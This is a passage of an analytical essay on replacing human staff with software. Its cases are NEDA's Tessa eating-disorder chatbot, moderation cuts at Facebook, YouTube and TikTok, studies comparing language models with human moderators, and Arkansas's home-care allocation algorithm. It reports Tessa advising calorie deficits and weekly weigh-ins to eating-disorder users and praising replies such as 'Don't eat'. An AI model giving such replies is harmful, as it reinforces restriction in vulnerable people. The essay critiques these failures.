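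Tessa sent users prompts, and an algorithm classified each typed answer as positive, negative or unsure. For some prompts, this classification determined the next message. Certain keywords, such as "hurting myself", set off a separate crisis module that referred the user to a hotline. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it used this algorithm. But the algorithm only chose among messages that people had written, so it could not have made up a diet plan.

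The company Cass (formerly X2AI) ran the software. In 2022 it added what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to compose new replies. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. But Thompson said NEDA "was never advised of these changes", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). In late May 2023 a NEDA spokesperson told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script", which suggests that the spokesperson, at least, did not know about the new feature.

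In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating-disorder association in Massachusetts, had already sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Rauws said this came from a script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the new generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen the new feature go wrong months before Maxwell did, perhaps without realising that software had composed the answer.

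### What the testers were told

Maxwell had struggled for years with an eating disorder that began in childhood. She asked Tessa for healthy eating tips, and whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder", according to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*. Tessa said yes and recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, with a maximum of 2,000 calories. It also recommended that she count calories and weigh herself weekly. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, asked Tessa some of the questions her patients ask and got much the same advice.

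NEDA's head of communications called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie", then deleted the comment after Maxwell sent her the screenshots, according to Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Disables Chatbot for 'Harmful' Responses After Firing Human Staff* (2023).

Most people would find this advice unremarkable, but for someone with anorexia or bulimia, restricting food and monitoring weight can be part of the illness, and the advice makes them look like healthy habits. BBC News' *USA: Eating disorder group pulls chatbot sharing diet advice* (2023) cites the American Academy of Family Physicians as saying that encouragement to lose weight can also lead to bingeing or purging. Rauws pointed out that Tessa had recommended consulting a healthcare provider. That offers little protection to Maxwell, who says following medical advice of this kind set off her disorder as a child.

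Thompson at first blamed "bad actors trying to trick Tessa" during a surge in traffic. VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) reports her claim that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages were unsuitable, or about 25. But that figure covers everything Tessa sent, including greetings and course material, so it does not measure the risk for a person with an eating disorder who asks how to lose weight. Maxwell's questions were also not tricks, since she had been asking doctors and dietitians the same ones for years.

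### What the developers had tested

Tessa had better evidence behind it than many mental-health chatbots. In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. The women's average age was 21, and 85% were White, according to the medical news site MDedge.

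Concerns about weight and shape fell further in the chatbot group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation at both three and six months, a small effect. Overall eating-disorder symptoms improved more in the chatbot group at three months but not at six. The groups did not differ in depression, anxiety or how much the women had absorbed the ideal of thinness. At six months, the odds of still being free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59).

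The trial compared Tessa with a waiting list, so it showed that Tessa was better than nothing for these women. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist on NEDA's research advisory council, told MDedge that this does not show how Tessa compares with other kinds of help. The trial did not compare Tessa with talking to a helpline volunteer.

The same team also documented Tessa's mistakes. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reviews 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and about 105,000 messages from the chatbot. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa sent a scripted reply congratulating the user on their hard work. Another user wrote that she had felt best about her body "when I was underweight and could see my bones", and Tessa's scripted reply was that it was awesome she could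 recognise such a moment.

Chan and colleagues replaced much of the chatbot's praise with neutral wording. After the change, if a user said they planned not to eat, the chatbot would thank them for thinking about the question. The researchers acknowledged that this still did not address the plan.

The team did not count the inappropriate replies or the missed warning signs. Reviewers had no rubric and flagged whatever seemed wrong to them, and the team did not measure how far they agreed, so readers cannot work out an error rate. The paper does report that the crisis module went off nine times, or about once in 5,800 comments. At least one was a false alarm, set off by a user who had resolved to stop "hurting myself" with negative talk about her body. The count also leaves out any users who were in danger but did not type a keyword.

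About half of the comments, 26,305 lines, date from 10 March 2020 onwards, when the team had already made many changes. The reviewers found only a few minor errors in these. But they were looking mainly for replies that spoiled the user's experience, and praise for eating less may not spoil it for someone who is trying to do so.

The paper came out in January 2022, a month before NEDA put Tessa on its website. It recommended that someone keep reading the transcripts after the program was finished, in case later changes introduced new faults. This would not have taken much time, since the original review took no more than 60 hours over six months. It is unclear whether anyone kept reading them. A reader who knew the scripts could have noticed replies that nobody on the team had written.

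### The people in the trial and the people on the helpline

The researchers had designed Tessa for people who did not yet have an eating disorder. Chan and colleagues used a screening survey to exclude anyone who appeared to have one, and gave those people details of other help, including NEDA's helpline. Once NEDA closed the helpline and promoted Tessa, people with eating disorders could end up using a chatbot that the researchers had considered unsuitable for them.

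(The screening was imperfect. It caught about 90% of anorexia cases but only 55% of cases of purging disorder, so a few participants probably did have a disorder.)

Many people who contacted the helpline would not have qualified for the trial. Katy Meta, a volunteer, told NPR about a suicidal girl who said she was 11 and had just told her parents about her eating disorder. They had replied that they did not believe in eating disorders. Another volunteer talked to an 11-year-old in Greece who was afraid of getting into trouble if her parents found out. Tessa's course was for adults and did not cover how to tell your parents. Its questions were written for users who could work through a lesson, but these girls needed someone to find out what was wrong and how urgent it was.

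The mismatch may have started before the helpline closed. NEDA offered Tessa to at-risk visitors but not to people it deemed to have eating disorders, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). But Fitzsimmons-Craft had told MDedge that NEDA would also offer it to people who screened positive for a disorder. In any case, Maxwell could open the chatbot and use it.

Sharp and colleagues add that results for a rule-based chatbot may not hold for one that uses AI, or even for the same chatbot after an upgrade. By May 2023, then, the trial was poor evidence of safety because the software and many of the likely users differed from those in the trial.

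It is possible to test a chatbot on the people it will serve. Researchers in Australia built ED ESSI, a scripted chatbot for people waiting for eating-disorder treatment, with help from health professionals and people who had recovered. They then ran a randomised trial with people on waiting lists, described in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*.

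### What staff knowledge could have prevented

NEDA gave Tessa a new purpose, Cass changed the software without making sure that NEDA knew, and helpline staff had no established role in testing it. Staff knowledge would have helped with each of these failures to a different degree.

Managers knew that people in crisis were calling and gave the number of them as a reason for closing the helpline, so ignorance of the callers does not explain the change of purpose. Fitzsimmons-Craft also said publicly that Tessa was not "a listening ear, maybe like the helpline was". *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (Harper, 2023) reproduces a union statement in which the associates objected to NEDA closing the helpline without "some kind of tested support in place". The associates could have told managers more about the callers, but they lacked the power to stop the decision.

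The associates could not have prevented the software change either, because they had no control over what Cass installed. A contract requiring notice of every change, and new tests before it went live, would have been a better safeguard. The testers would still have needed to know what to ask, and helpline experience could have made the most difference there.

After announcing the helpline's closure, NEDA invited helpline volunteers to become "testers" for Tessa. It is unclear how many accepted, what they asked, or whether anyone acted on their answers. By then the paid associates, who knew most about emergencies, were due to leave.

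Conason believes that consulting people with experience of eating disorders would have exposed the diet advice. There is good reason to agree, since she and Maxwell both found it with ordinary questions. Yet Faith Fischetti, a 22-year-old volunteer, had tried Tessa on her own after hearing of the closure, using questions that she knew people asked. She got irrelevant links, and did not report any diet advice. When a Gizmodo reporter typed "I hate my body" in late May, Tessa did not reply at all. A volunteer who spent ten minutes with the chatbot might therefore have found it useless without discovering that it was dangerous. Repeated tests with many different questions would have had a better chance. (*Psychiatric Times* complained in 2025 that companies had released general-purpose chatbots without stress-testing them for safety either.)

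The diet advice is also a doubtful example of lost tacit knowledge. NEDA's policy already ruled out such advice, and Fitzsimmons-Craft's team knew the danger as well as any volunteer. Cass had added a feature that could break the policy, and nobody caught it in time.

If the closure destroyed unwritten knowledge, it was more likely knowledge of how to handle conversations like Meta's, such as how to keep a frightened child talking or how to tell when a question about food is really about something else. This is conjecture, because the published accounts contain only a few such conversations and don't record how they turned out. The helpline stayed closed after NEDA withdrew Tessa, so the volunteers had no chance to show what they could do that the chatbot could not.

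## Social media platforms with fewer moderators

Content moderators decide whether posts and videos break a social media platform's rules. Unlike NEDA's volunteers, they rarely talk to the people they protect, and software has long done most of the sorting. But some large companies have run their platforms with far fewer moderators and published figures for the period. Facebook and YouTube sent moderators home in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and brought many of them back within months. TikTok began cutting its British safety staff in 2024 and was still cutting safety jobs elsewhere in 2026. Most of the figures count what the companies removed, not what users saw.

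### What moderators know

Users who want to break a written rule learn to avoid the words it covers. In *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*, Wootton-Cane reports that one TikTok moderator described "cat and mouse" games in which commenters used certain emojis to get round the rules, and said the company's AI often missed them. The moderator also said that a gun-detection model reacted to fingers held in the shape of a gun, and that a blood-detection model often picked out stains on a wall.

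The mistakes about guns and blood are ordinary recognition errors that better software can correct. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Ali Law, TikTok's director of public policy for northern Europe, telling MPs that AI could now distinguish a knife in a cooking video from a knife in an attack. A couple of years earlier, he said, it could not necessarily do so.

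The emoji codes are a harder problem because users agree on their meaning and can change it once the platform works it out. In Collins's scheme, knowing what the codes mean is collective tacit knowledge. A list of suspicious emojis might soon be out of date, but a moderator who reads such comments every day can notice when a harmless symbol starts turning up in odd places.

Meaning also depends on who is speaking. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves. A policy can allow this, but someone still has to recognise it. In languages with little digital text, moderation software has less training data. Participants in *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in such languages, recommended software that splits words into meaningful parts, such as stems and endings, instead of common letter sequences. Some advised against multilingual models because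 these misread context in different language families.

Moderators also judge whether a user is in danger. Another TikTok moderator told Wootton-Cane that about 90% of what she saw came from children, many of them clearly under 13, the platform's minimum age. Most of those videos had reached her because of references to suicide. She thought judging them took "human emotion". She did not explain what she looked for, and perhaps could not have.

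This testimony comes from people who were fighting to keep their jobs. Their working conditions also limited how much judgement they could use. One moderator said TikTok had at one point expected her to watch 1,200 videos a day, which leaves 24 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift without breaks. At that pace, a moderator sees many patterns but cannot think about any one video for long. Software tracked whether moderators kept moving the mouse.

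There is little independent evidence about moderators' work. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), which draws on workers from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents, observes that researchers rarely question the people who do this work, partly because companies make it difficult. Most studies of how platforms govern themselves therefore rely on assumptions about what moderators do. Observational studies of moderators, like the one of doctors' receptionists, are hard to find.

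### How software and reviewers divide the work

A platform typically uses a classifier, a model that scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule. Software can remove posts with very high scores and leave up those with very low ones. Reviewers judge the posts in between.

Software also looks for copies of material that the platform has already banned. A person first has to decide that an image or video breaks the rules. A program then computes a digital fingerprint of it and checks new uploads for identical or nearly identical fingerprints. A single human decision can therefore determine whether thousands of copies are removed.

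If human reviewers go home, a company must still decide what to do with posts that its software cannot classify confidently. Suppose 400 of 1,000 such posts break the rules. Leaving them all up would miss those 400, while removing them all would take down 600 acceptable posts. The company can remove only some of them, but it would need better software to eliminate both kinds of error. In spring 2020, Facebook ended up removing too little of some kinds of material, while YouTube chose to remove too much.

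### Facebook and Instagram in spring 2020

Facebook, which also owned Instagram, published quarterly counts of the content it "took action on", mostly by removing it. The counts below come from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). Reviewers went home about two weeks before the end of the first quarter.

| Content acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Change |
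|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,400 | −52% |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | +308% |

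In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020), the company's vice president for integrity, attributed the falls to the shortage of reviewers. Rosen explained that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide, self-injury and child exploitation, and that their work also improved the software that finds copies of those posts. With fewer people making first decisions, the software had fewer new examples to look for.

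Hate speech removals, by contrast, more than doubled because Facebook had extended its automated detection. It had expanded some of the technology in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian, and improved detection in English and then Burmese. The increase does not prove that the software was accurate, because wrongful removals are usually discovered through appeals, which Facebook often could not offer during these months.

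The pandemic cannot explain all of the fall in the number of self-injury items Facebook acted on, from about 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 911,000 in the second quarter of 2020. The count had already fallen by two-thirds before the second quarter began, and reviewers were at work for most of that time. Matching software may have removed many copies of a few items in late 2019, which would make that quarter's count unusually high.

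Instagram's self-injury count is better evidence, as it had been rising before it dropped by 79%. It returned to about 1.3 million in the third quarter, when more reviewers were back at work, according to Facebook's next enforcement report. It is unlikely to be a coincidence that the count fell when reviewers were absent and recovered as they returned, although the pandemic may also have changed what people posted.

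The evidence on child exploitation is less clear, because the count fell by half on Instagram but rose slightly on Facebook. If the shortage of reviewers was the main cause of the drop on Instagram, something else must have offset it on Facebook. One guess is that Facebook had more copies of known images for its software to match.

The counts also do not measure how much more harm users saw. Rosen said the company had given priority to the most harmful posts, so the ones it missed may have been milder on average. Facebook estimated that fewer than 0.05% of views on either app were of content that broke the rules on suicide and self-injury. Because that figure is only an upper limit, the share could have doubled from 0.02% to 0.04% without changing it.

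### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube faced the same shortage but made the opposite choice, letting software remove more videos without human review even though it knew some of them would not break its rules. It was especially strict about violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. In a blog post that August, YouTube explained that it could instead have limited enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle.

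Between April and June 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and the number of videos YouTube put back rose from about 41,000 to 160,000. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25% to about 50%.

YouTube restored about 1.4% of the videos it removed, double the earlier share. The true error rate was probably higher, because many people whose videos were wrongly removed never appealed. But it was probably well below the roughly 50% success rate of appeals, since owners appealed against fewer than 3% of removals and people who appeal are more likely to have a good case.

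YouTube's low threshold for removal was easier to defend for a video site than it would have been for posts about self-injury, because someone who loses a harmless video can complain and get it back. A teenager who writes about wanting to die may need help more than she needs the post removed, and removing it might cut her off from people who would have replied.

Both companies lost reviewers' time but kept most of their knowledge, so the reviewers who came back could presumably pick up where they had left off. The 2020 figures are therefore good evidence that platforms depended on people, but only weak evidence of what happens when a company permanently lets experienced people go.

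### TikTok's cuts in London

In October 2024, TikTok told at least 125 of its roughly 500 British safety staff that their jobs were at risk, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). On 22 August 2025 the company announced a larger cut, which eventually put more than 400 London jobs at risk. Staff had planned to vote a week later on whether to unionise.

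As at NEDA, the timing led to accusations of union-busting. TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*, an open letter organised by Britain's main federation of trade unions, said that the cuts would in effect end content moderation in London and warned that TikTok was replacing skilled staff with "unproven" AI and badly paid workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. Moderators told Wootton-Cane that people hired abroad might lack the cultural knowledge to judge British videos. Moving the work abroad can therefore lose local knowledge too, although TikTok has a point when it disputes that it is simply replacing people with software.

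Two moderators began legal action against TikTok in December 2025. Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* states that internal documents from May 2025 described some kinds of moderation as complex enough to require human judgement. Foxglove, a non-profit that backs tech workers in court, was supporting the moderators, so it had an interest in presenting the documents that way. Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months* reports that four former workers brought a second claim. TikTok has called the allegations baseless.

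In *'We wouldn't let our children on the app'*, Carroll (2025) reported that moderators had warned that young people might see more harmful content. These warnings are too general to check without figures on what young people saw.

### TikTok's case

The unions had addressed their open letter to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Law responded in a letter to the committee on 20 October 2025, saying that most of the affected staff were not in frontline moderation roles, according to The Independent. Quinn reported in *Campaigners Demand TikTok “Comes Clean” Over AI Job Cuts* that about a third worked in a team that provided services such as labelling data for AI, and that automation already accounted for 86% of removals.

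Law told the committee in person on 24 March 2026 that TikTok had completed the cuts at the end of 2025. He said that some of the affected staff had labelled content for AI, a job that technical progress had made obsolete, and that others had trained teams to interpret the community guidelines. The remaining specialists, he said, could now concentrate on trends and difficult cases while software handled the 100 million videos that users uploaded each day.

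Law's description of the roles is less reassuring than he intended, because someone who teaches moderators to interpret the guidelines knows where the written rules are unclear and what the company has decided to do about it. The people who label examples make the judgements that classifiers learn from. TikTok may have lost little if AI now labels content as well as they did. But any loss could take time to appear, because a classifier trained on last year's labels will still recognise the tricks people used then.

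Law also said that human moderators were receiving 76% less of the most graphic violent or sexual material. This helps moderators, since watching such material all day can damage their health, but users benefit only if the software makes the right decisions about the videos that moderators no longer see.

After Law's October letter, the committee asked how TikTok would protect users and whether it had assessed the risks. Law replied on 7 November 2025 that company analysis pointed to a positive effect on safety, but he did not include the data or the risk assessment. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, responded that TikTok had "come up empty", according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). In March Law said that TikTok had tested the changes for speed and effectiveness before making them, and had shared some of the results with Ofcom, the British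 regulator. MPs have not published those results, so outsiders cannot check which cases the tests included. The test-writers probably took their cases from the existing guidelines, so the tests could have missed things moderators knew that the guidelines did not cover.

A police report published on the day of the hearing found that sex offenders were using virtual gifts on TikTok's livestreams to reward children for acts such as doing handstands in a skirt. Daniel Zeichner, an MP on the committee, told Law that "A human being would spot that instantly." Law replied that the police had information from outside the platform that would help TikTok improve its tools. Zeichner may be right that a person watching the stream and the gifts together would notice. Neither a handstand nor a gift to a streamer of the right age breaks a rule, so the danger lies in the combination. But the hearing produced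 no evidence that London moderators had ever caught this pattern, or that it became more common after they left.

### What TikTok's figures measure

After the hearing Law sent the committee worldwide figures for the last quarter of 2025, alongside those for a year earlier. The letter from TikTok (2026) includes these:

| | October–December 2024 | October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 153.1 million | 175.3 million |
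| Violating videos as a share of all published | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Misinformation videos removed | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Misinformation removed before any user reported it | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Misinformation removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Misinformation removed before anyone had watched it | 80.1% | 93.0% |

TikTok became substantially faster at removing misinformation, and it is better for 93% of the removed videos to have had no viewers than 80%. But the percentages in the last three rows are shares of the misinformation TikTok found, so they exclude misleading videos that nobody recognised.

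The share of published videos that broke the rules looks more like a measure of harm, but it could fall either because users posted fewer bad videos or because TikTok recognised fewer of them. It is also hard to reconcile with Law's figure of 100 million uploads a day. If the 175 million videos removed were 0.5% of those published, users uploaded nearly four times that many. Since TikTok finished the London cuts only at the end of 2025, the later column covers a quarter when some of the staff were still leaving.

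TikTok has most often cited the share of removals that are automated. The company put it at 80% in October 2024 and 86% a year later. Wootton-Cane reported 91% soon afterwards, and by the second quarter of 2026 automation accounted for more than 97% of 188 million removals, according to Elton (2026) in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*.

The automated share of removals can rise even if the software does not improve. Suppose software removes 90 harmful videos and moderators remove ten. If the company then cuts staff and the moderators remove only three, the automated share rises from 90% to 97%, and seven more harmful videos stay online. Total removals at TikTok increased, so this cannot fully explain the rise there. Still, if the percentages are comparable, removals by people fell from about 30 million a quarter in late 2024 to under 6 million in spring 2026. The software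 probably took over most of those removals, since that was the purpose of the change, but the figures cannot show whether it took over all of them. Lynda Ouazar, one of the four former workers who brought the second claim, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what gets past the algorithm. The company has published the least about those videos.

As of early December 2026, neither TikTok nor Ofcom had published a measure of whether users saw more or less harmful material after the cuts. Ofcom may be able to produce one. In February 2026 it ordered TikTok, Meta and X to supply detailed moderation data, including how many users had encountered harmful content (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*, 2026). The companies challenged the orders, and the High Court ruled against them on 30 October in what Hudson (*Social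 media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*, 2026) described as the first legal test of this power. The ruling gives Ofcom the data, but the public may not see it. A fair comparison would also need figures from before August 2025, collected in the same way.

TikTok dismissed more trust and safety staff around the world in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). The company said it was centralising work in key hubs and did not attribute these cuts to AI. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported that about 300 workers in Dublin were to leave overall, although the company was also creating 320 posts. A further round of cuts followed in September. A contractor that moderated content for Meta in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end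 of its contract, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

### Language models compared with human reviewers

The classifiers of 2020 learned from labelled examples, and people had to supply new examples whenever the rules changed. A company can now have a large language model apply its policy by putting the policy in the prompt, which makes rules much quicker to change. The system also depends more on the written policy, so anything moderators knew that the policy omits has to come from the model's general training.

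*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared human reviewers with models that can process video. The task was brand safety, which means deciding whether an advertiser would want to appear beside a video. The study scored both by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged videos that deserved it) with recall *R* (the share of deserving videos that were flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

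A reviewer who flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, and so gets a low F1 score. People scored higher than every model, though not by an enormous margin, in all three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Google's Gemini models had recall above 0.90 throughout, and the study suggests using models as a first filter, with people checking the results. Mistakes in brand safety are also less serious than mistakes in child protection, since they usually just cause an advertiser some embarrassment.

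Judging hate speech depends more on culture. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), three language models judged 171 Korean examples, and people judged the ones on which the models disagreed. The models agreed on 143 and were right about 78% of those. On the other 28, the human reviewers were right on 75% and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 43%. The reviewers were three graduate students, two from Indonesia and one from Germany, none of them native Korean speakers.

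The large apparent advantage for people rests on only 28 examples, which the researchers selected because the models had disagreed on them. Any model will look bad on examples chosen that way. More usefully, disagreement between models was a fairly good sign that a case needed a person, though it would not have helped with the 31 examples on which all the models agreed and were wrong.

More recent models still handle reclaimed slurs poorly. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited a range of moderation systems and found that none reliably matched the judgement of the communities concerned. All of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Whether a system was built specifically for moderation made little difference.

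Chance and Chang also tried to correct the systems by adding explicit definitions. Only the systems that take their policy from the prompt responded, and the definitions changed their explanations more than their decisions. A reviewer who read only the explanations might well think the correction had worked. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to preserve moderators' knowledge by writing it into the prompt. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026), written rules fall short partly because a model learns language from past text, while users keep changing what their words mean.

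None of these studies compares a current model with a platform's own trained moderators on posts about suicide or child grooming, where missing a harmful post can be most serious. TikTok could run such a comparison, and may already have done so in its tests. Moderators might be reluctant to help if they expect to lose their jobs because of the result.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates how many human moderators a platform would still need. It tested classifiers and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, on tweets in several languages. In every language, full automation would either have removed large amounts of innocent material or missed a substantial share of the hate speech. Models did particularly badly in non-European languages, and worse in English than in several other European languages.

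The classifiers were much better at ranking posts than at making final decisions. Reviewers who read only the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores would find about half of the hateful ones. The researchers then simulated software ranking posts for people to review. With the best publicly available models and the numbers of moderators that platforms had reported, this prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech, on average across six languages. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a comparable one.

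## Home care in Arkansas and robots in a Japanese care home

Unlike content moderators, nurses employed by the state of Arkansas met the people they made decisions about. For about 17 years, they visited disabled people at home and used their own judgement to decide how many hours of paid help each person should get. In 2016 an algorithm took over that decision, but nurses kept making the visits. At a nursing home in Japan, by contrast, staff kept making decisions about residents, but robots took over some of the lifting, comforting and entertaining that brought staff close to them.

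### From a nurse's decision to a formula

The Arkansas programme, called ARChoices since 2016, is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. It pays carers to help people wash, dress, eat and use the toilet so they can stay out of nursing homes. In 2018 it served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

Until 2013 a nurse asked about 30 questions and then set the hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for clients by the non-profit law firm that took the state to court. From 2013 the nurse worked through a form with more than 280 questions, but she still set the hours herself. In 2016 the state kept the long form and took the decision away from her. The visit and the questions stayed the same, which makes this an unusually clear case of staff losing discretion. (It is not a perfect one, because the state merged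 two programmes with different limits at the same time.)

The new method, known as Resource Utilization Groups, had three steps:

1. The nurse filled in the form. For everyday tasks such as eating, she scored the person from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent).
2. Software took about 60 of the answers, including diagnoses and treatments, and followed branching rules to sort the person into one of 23 groups.
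3. The group fixed the person's weekly hours. The state had chosen a number for each group, from six to 81.

By September 2016 nobody had qualified for the highest number of hours, 81, and that November only 158 people were in the group that received 46.

The state's chief justice, Kemp (2017), noted in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* that a nurse who thought the result was wrong could not move the person to another group. The child-protection staff in the next section did have the power to override.

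Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity, received 56 hours of care a week until February 2016, when the algorithm reduced this to 32. Cerebral palsy is lifelong, so recovery cannot explain the cut. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, had her weekly hours cut from 40 to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she could not prepare it, and had sat in soiled clothing until her skin became irritated. The seven people who sued in state court had lost 43% of their hours on average.

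They were not typical, though. In May 2016 the state found that 47% of people on the programme had lost hours, while 43% had gained some. Legal Aid argued that the most severely disabled had lost the most. This matches the clients it saw, but people whose hours had gone up had no reason to call a lawyer. The state had no figures for the size of the changes, so it is unclear whether the programme became less generous overall.

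### Conditions that the software missed

The first errors emerged in October 2016, during a federal trial over the home care hours of an elderly woman, Ethel Jacobs. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who had been developing such algorithms since the 1980s, was explaining the system to the court. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer, asked him to work out Jacobs's group from her answers. Fries's result differed from the software's. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted a mistake and said that Jacobs would get her hours back.

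The software supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that left out problems related to diabetes. Fries later reported that the omission had disadvantaged about 19% of people on the programme. He did not call it an error, because New York used the same version, but he thought the version that included diabetes suited Arkansas slightly better. The supplier had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, and admitted the mistake. This mistake produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours. Ledgerwood and Jones may have been among them.

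These faults had little to do with tacit knowledge, since every nurse knows that diabetes and cerebral palsy affect how much care a person needs, and the algorithm's designers knew it too. But nurses with discretion would have limited the damage. If the software's figure had been only a suggestion, a nurse could have given 56 hours instead of 32 to a man who could not feed himself, and enough such disagreements might have led someone to check the software. Instead, nurses told clients that the computer had decided. Appeals did not expose the faults either. At one point, only nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won, mostly on procedural grounds.

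Unlike the nurses on NHS Direct, the Arkansas nurses could not steer the software, because they did not know how it turned answers into hours of care. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the head of the responsible division and his senior staff did not know either, and testified that they knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. For some clients, a score of 3 ("limited assistance") instead of 4 ("extensive assistance") on one of a few questions meant losing dozens of hours a month. A nurse might hesitate between the two scores for someone who has good days and bad days, without knowing how many hours depended on her choice.

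### The amputee with no foot problems

De Liban kept a list of results he considered absurd. In one case, an assessor had answered the form's question about foot problems by recording that a client had none, because the client was an amputee.

The answer is correct, since the amputated foot is gone. But the question was presumably on the form because people with foot problems find it harder to stand and walk, and so need more help. Its writer had in mind people with feet, for whom "no foot problems" suggests that they can get about. The software cannot distinguish them from an amputee, whose missing foot is a reason for needing more help.

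When the nurse set the client's care hours herself, her answer on the form could not mislead her, because she had seen the client. Once the software set the hours, filling in the form more carefully would not have helped. She could have corrected the result on this question only by recording a foot problem that the client did not have.

De Liban did not report how many hours of care, if any, the client lost because of the answer. Other questions, such as those about getting in and out of bed, should have picked up some of the need. (Fries also disputed another item on De Liban's list, that catching pneumonia could reduce a person's hours.) Adding "amputated" as a possible answer would easily fix the fault. But someone has to see such a case first and tell whoever maintains the form, and in Arkansas the nurses who saw these cases no longer had any say in the result.

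### Why the state wanted a formula

The state argued that the old system was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that people with the same needs should get the same hours whichever nurse assessed them. It also had to satisfy federal regulators. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says they approved ARChoices on the understanding that it would use "an objective tool". In June 2018 George Failla, a federal Medicaid official, wrote that his agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. De Liban replied that federal rules did not require an algorithm, and that Arkansas nurses had used discretion before 2016.

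The worry about nurses is reasonable. There is no obvious reason why nurses in Arkansas would have been more consistent than the clinicians on NHS 111, and someone who gets a strict nurse has a fair complaint. However, the state did not publish evidence that its nurses had been biased or inconsistent.

An algorithm is also only as consistent as the answers entered into it. De Liban said the same people, in the same condition, got wildly different scores at different assessments, while Fries said studies suggested this rarely happened. Small differences in the answers matter more when the system has sharp cut-offs. Two nurses who disagreed slightly about how much help a client needed on the toilet might once have given her 38 and 40 hours. If one now enters a 3 and the other a 4, she could be placed in groups whose allotments differ by many hours.

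Fries argued that an algorithm helps officials make the best use of whatever money they have. The state estimated that it spent about $18,000 a year on an average person in ARChoices and about $50,000 on someone in an institution, so cutting hours saves money only if people can still manage at home. The state does not seem to have planned to spend less overall. In *Financial Impact Statement*, filed for the 2016 package, Cloud forecast $25.1 million of extra spending in the first full year, mainly because of higher payments to care providers.

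The algorithm determined only how much care one group should get relative to another. The state chose the actual hours, and it later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind its choice. If the state had assigned 56 hours to Ledgerwood's group, his hours would not have changed. Some of the harm therefore came from a decision about how generous to be, which nursing knowledge would not have settled.

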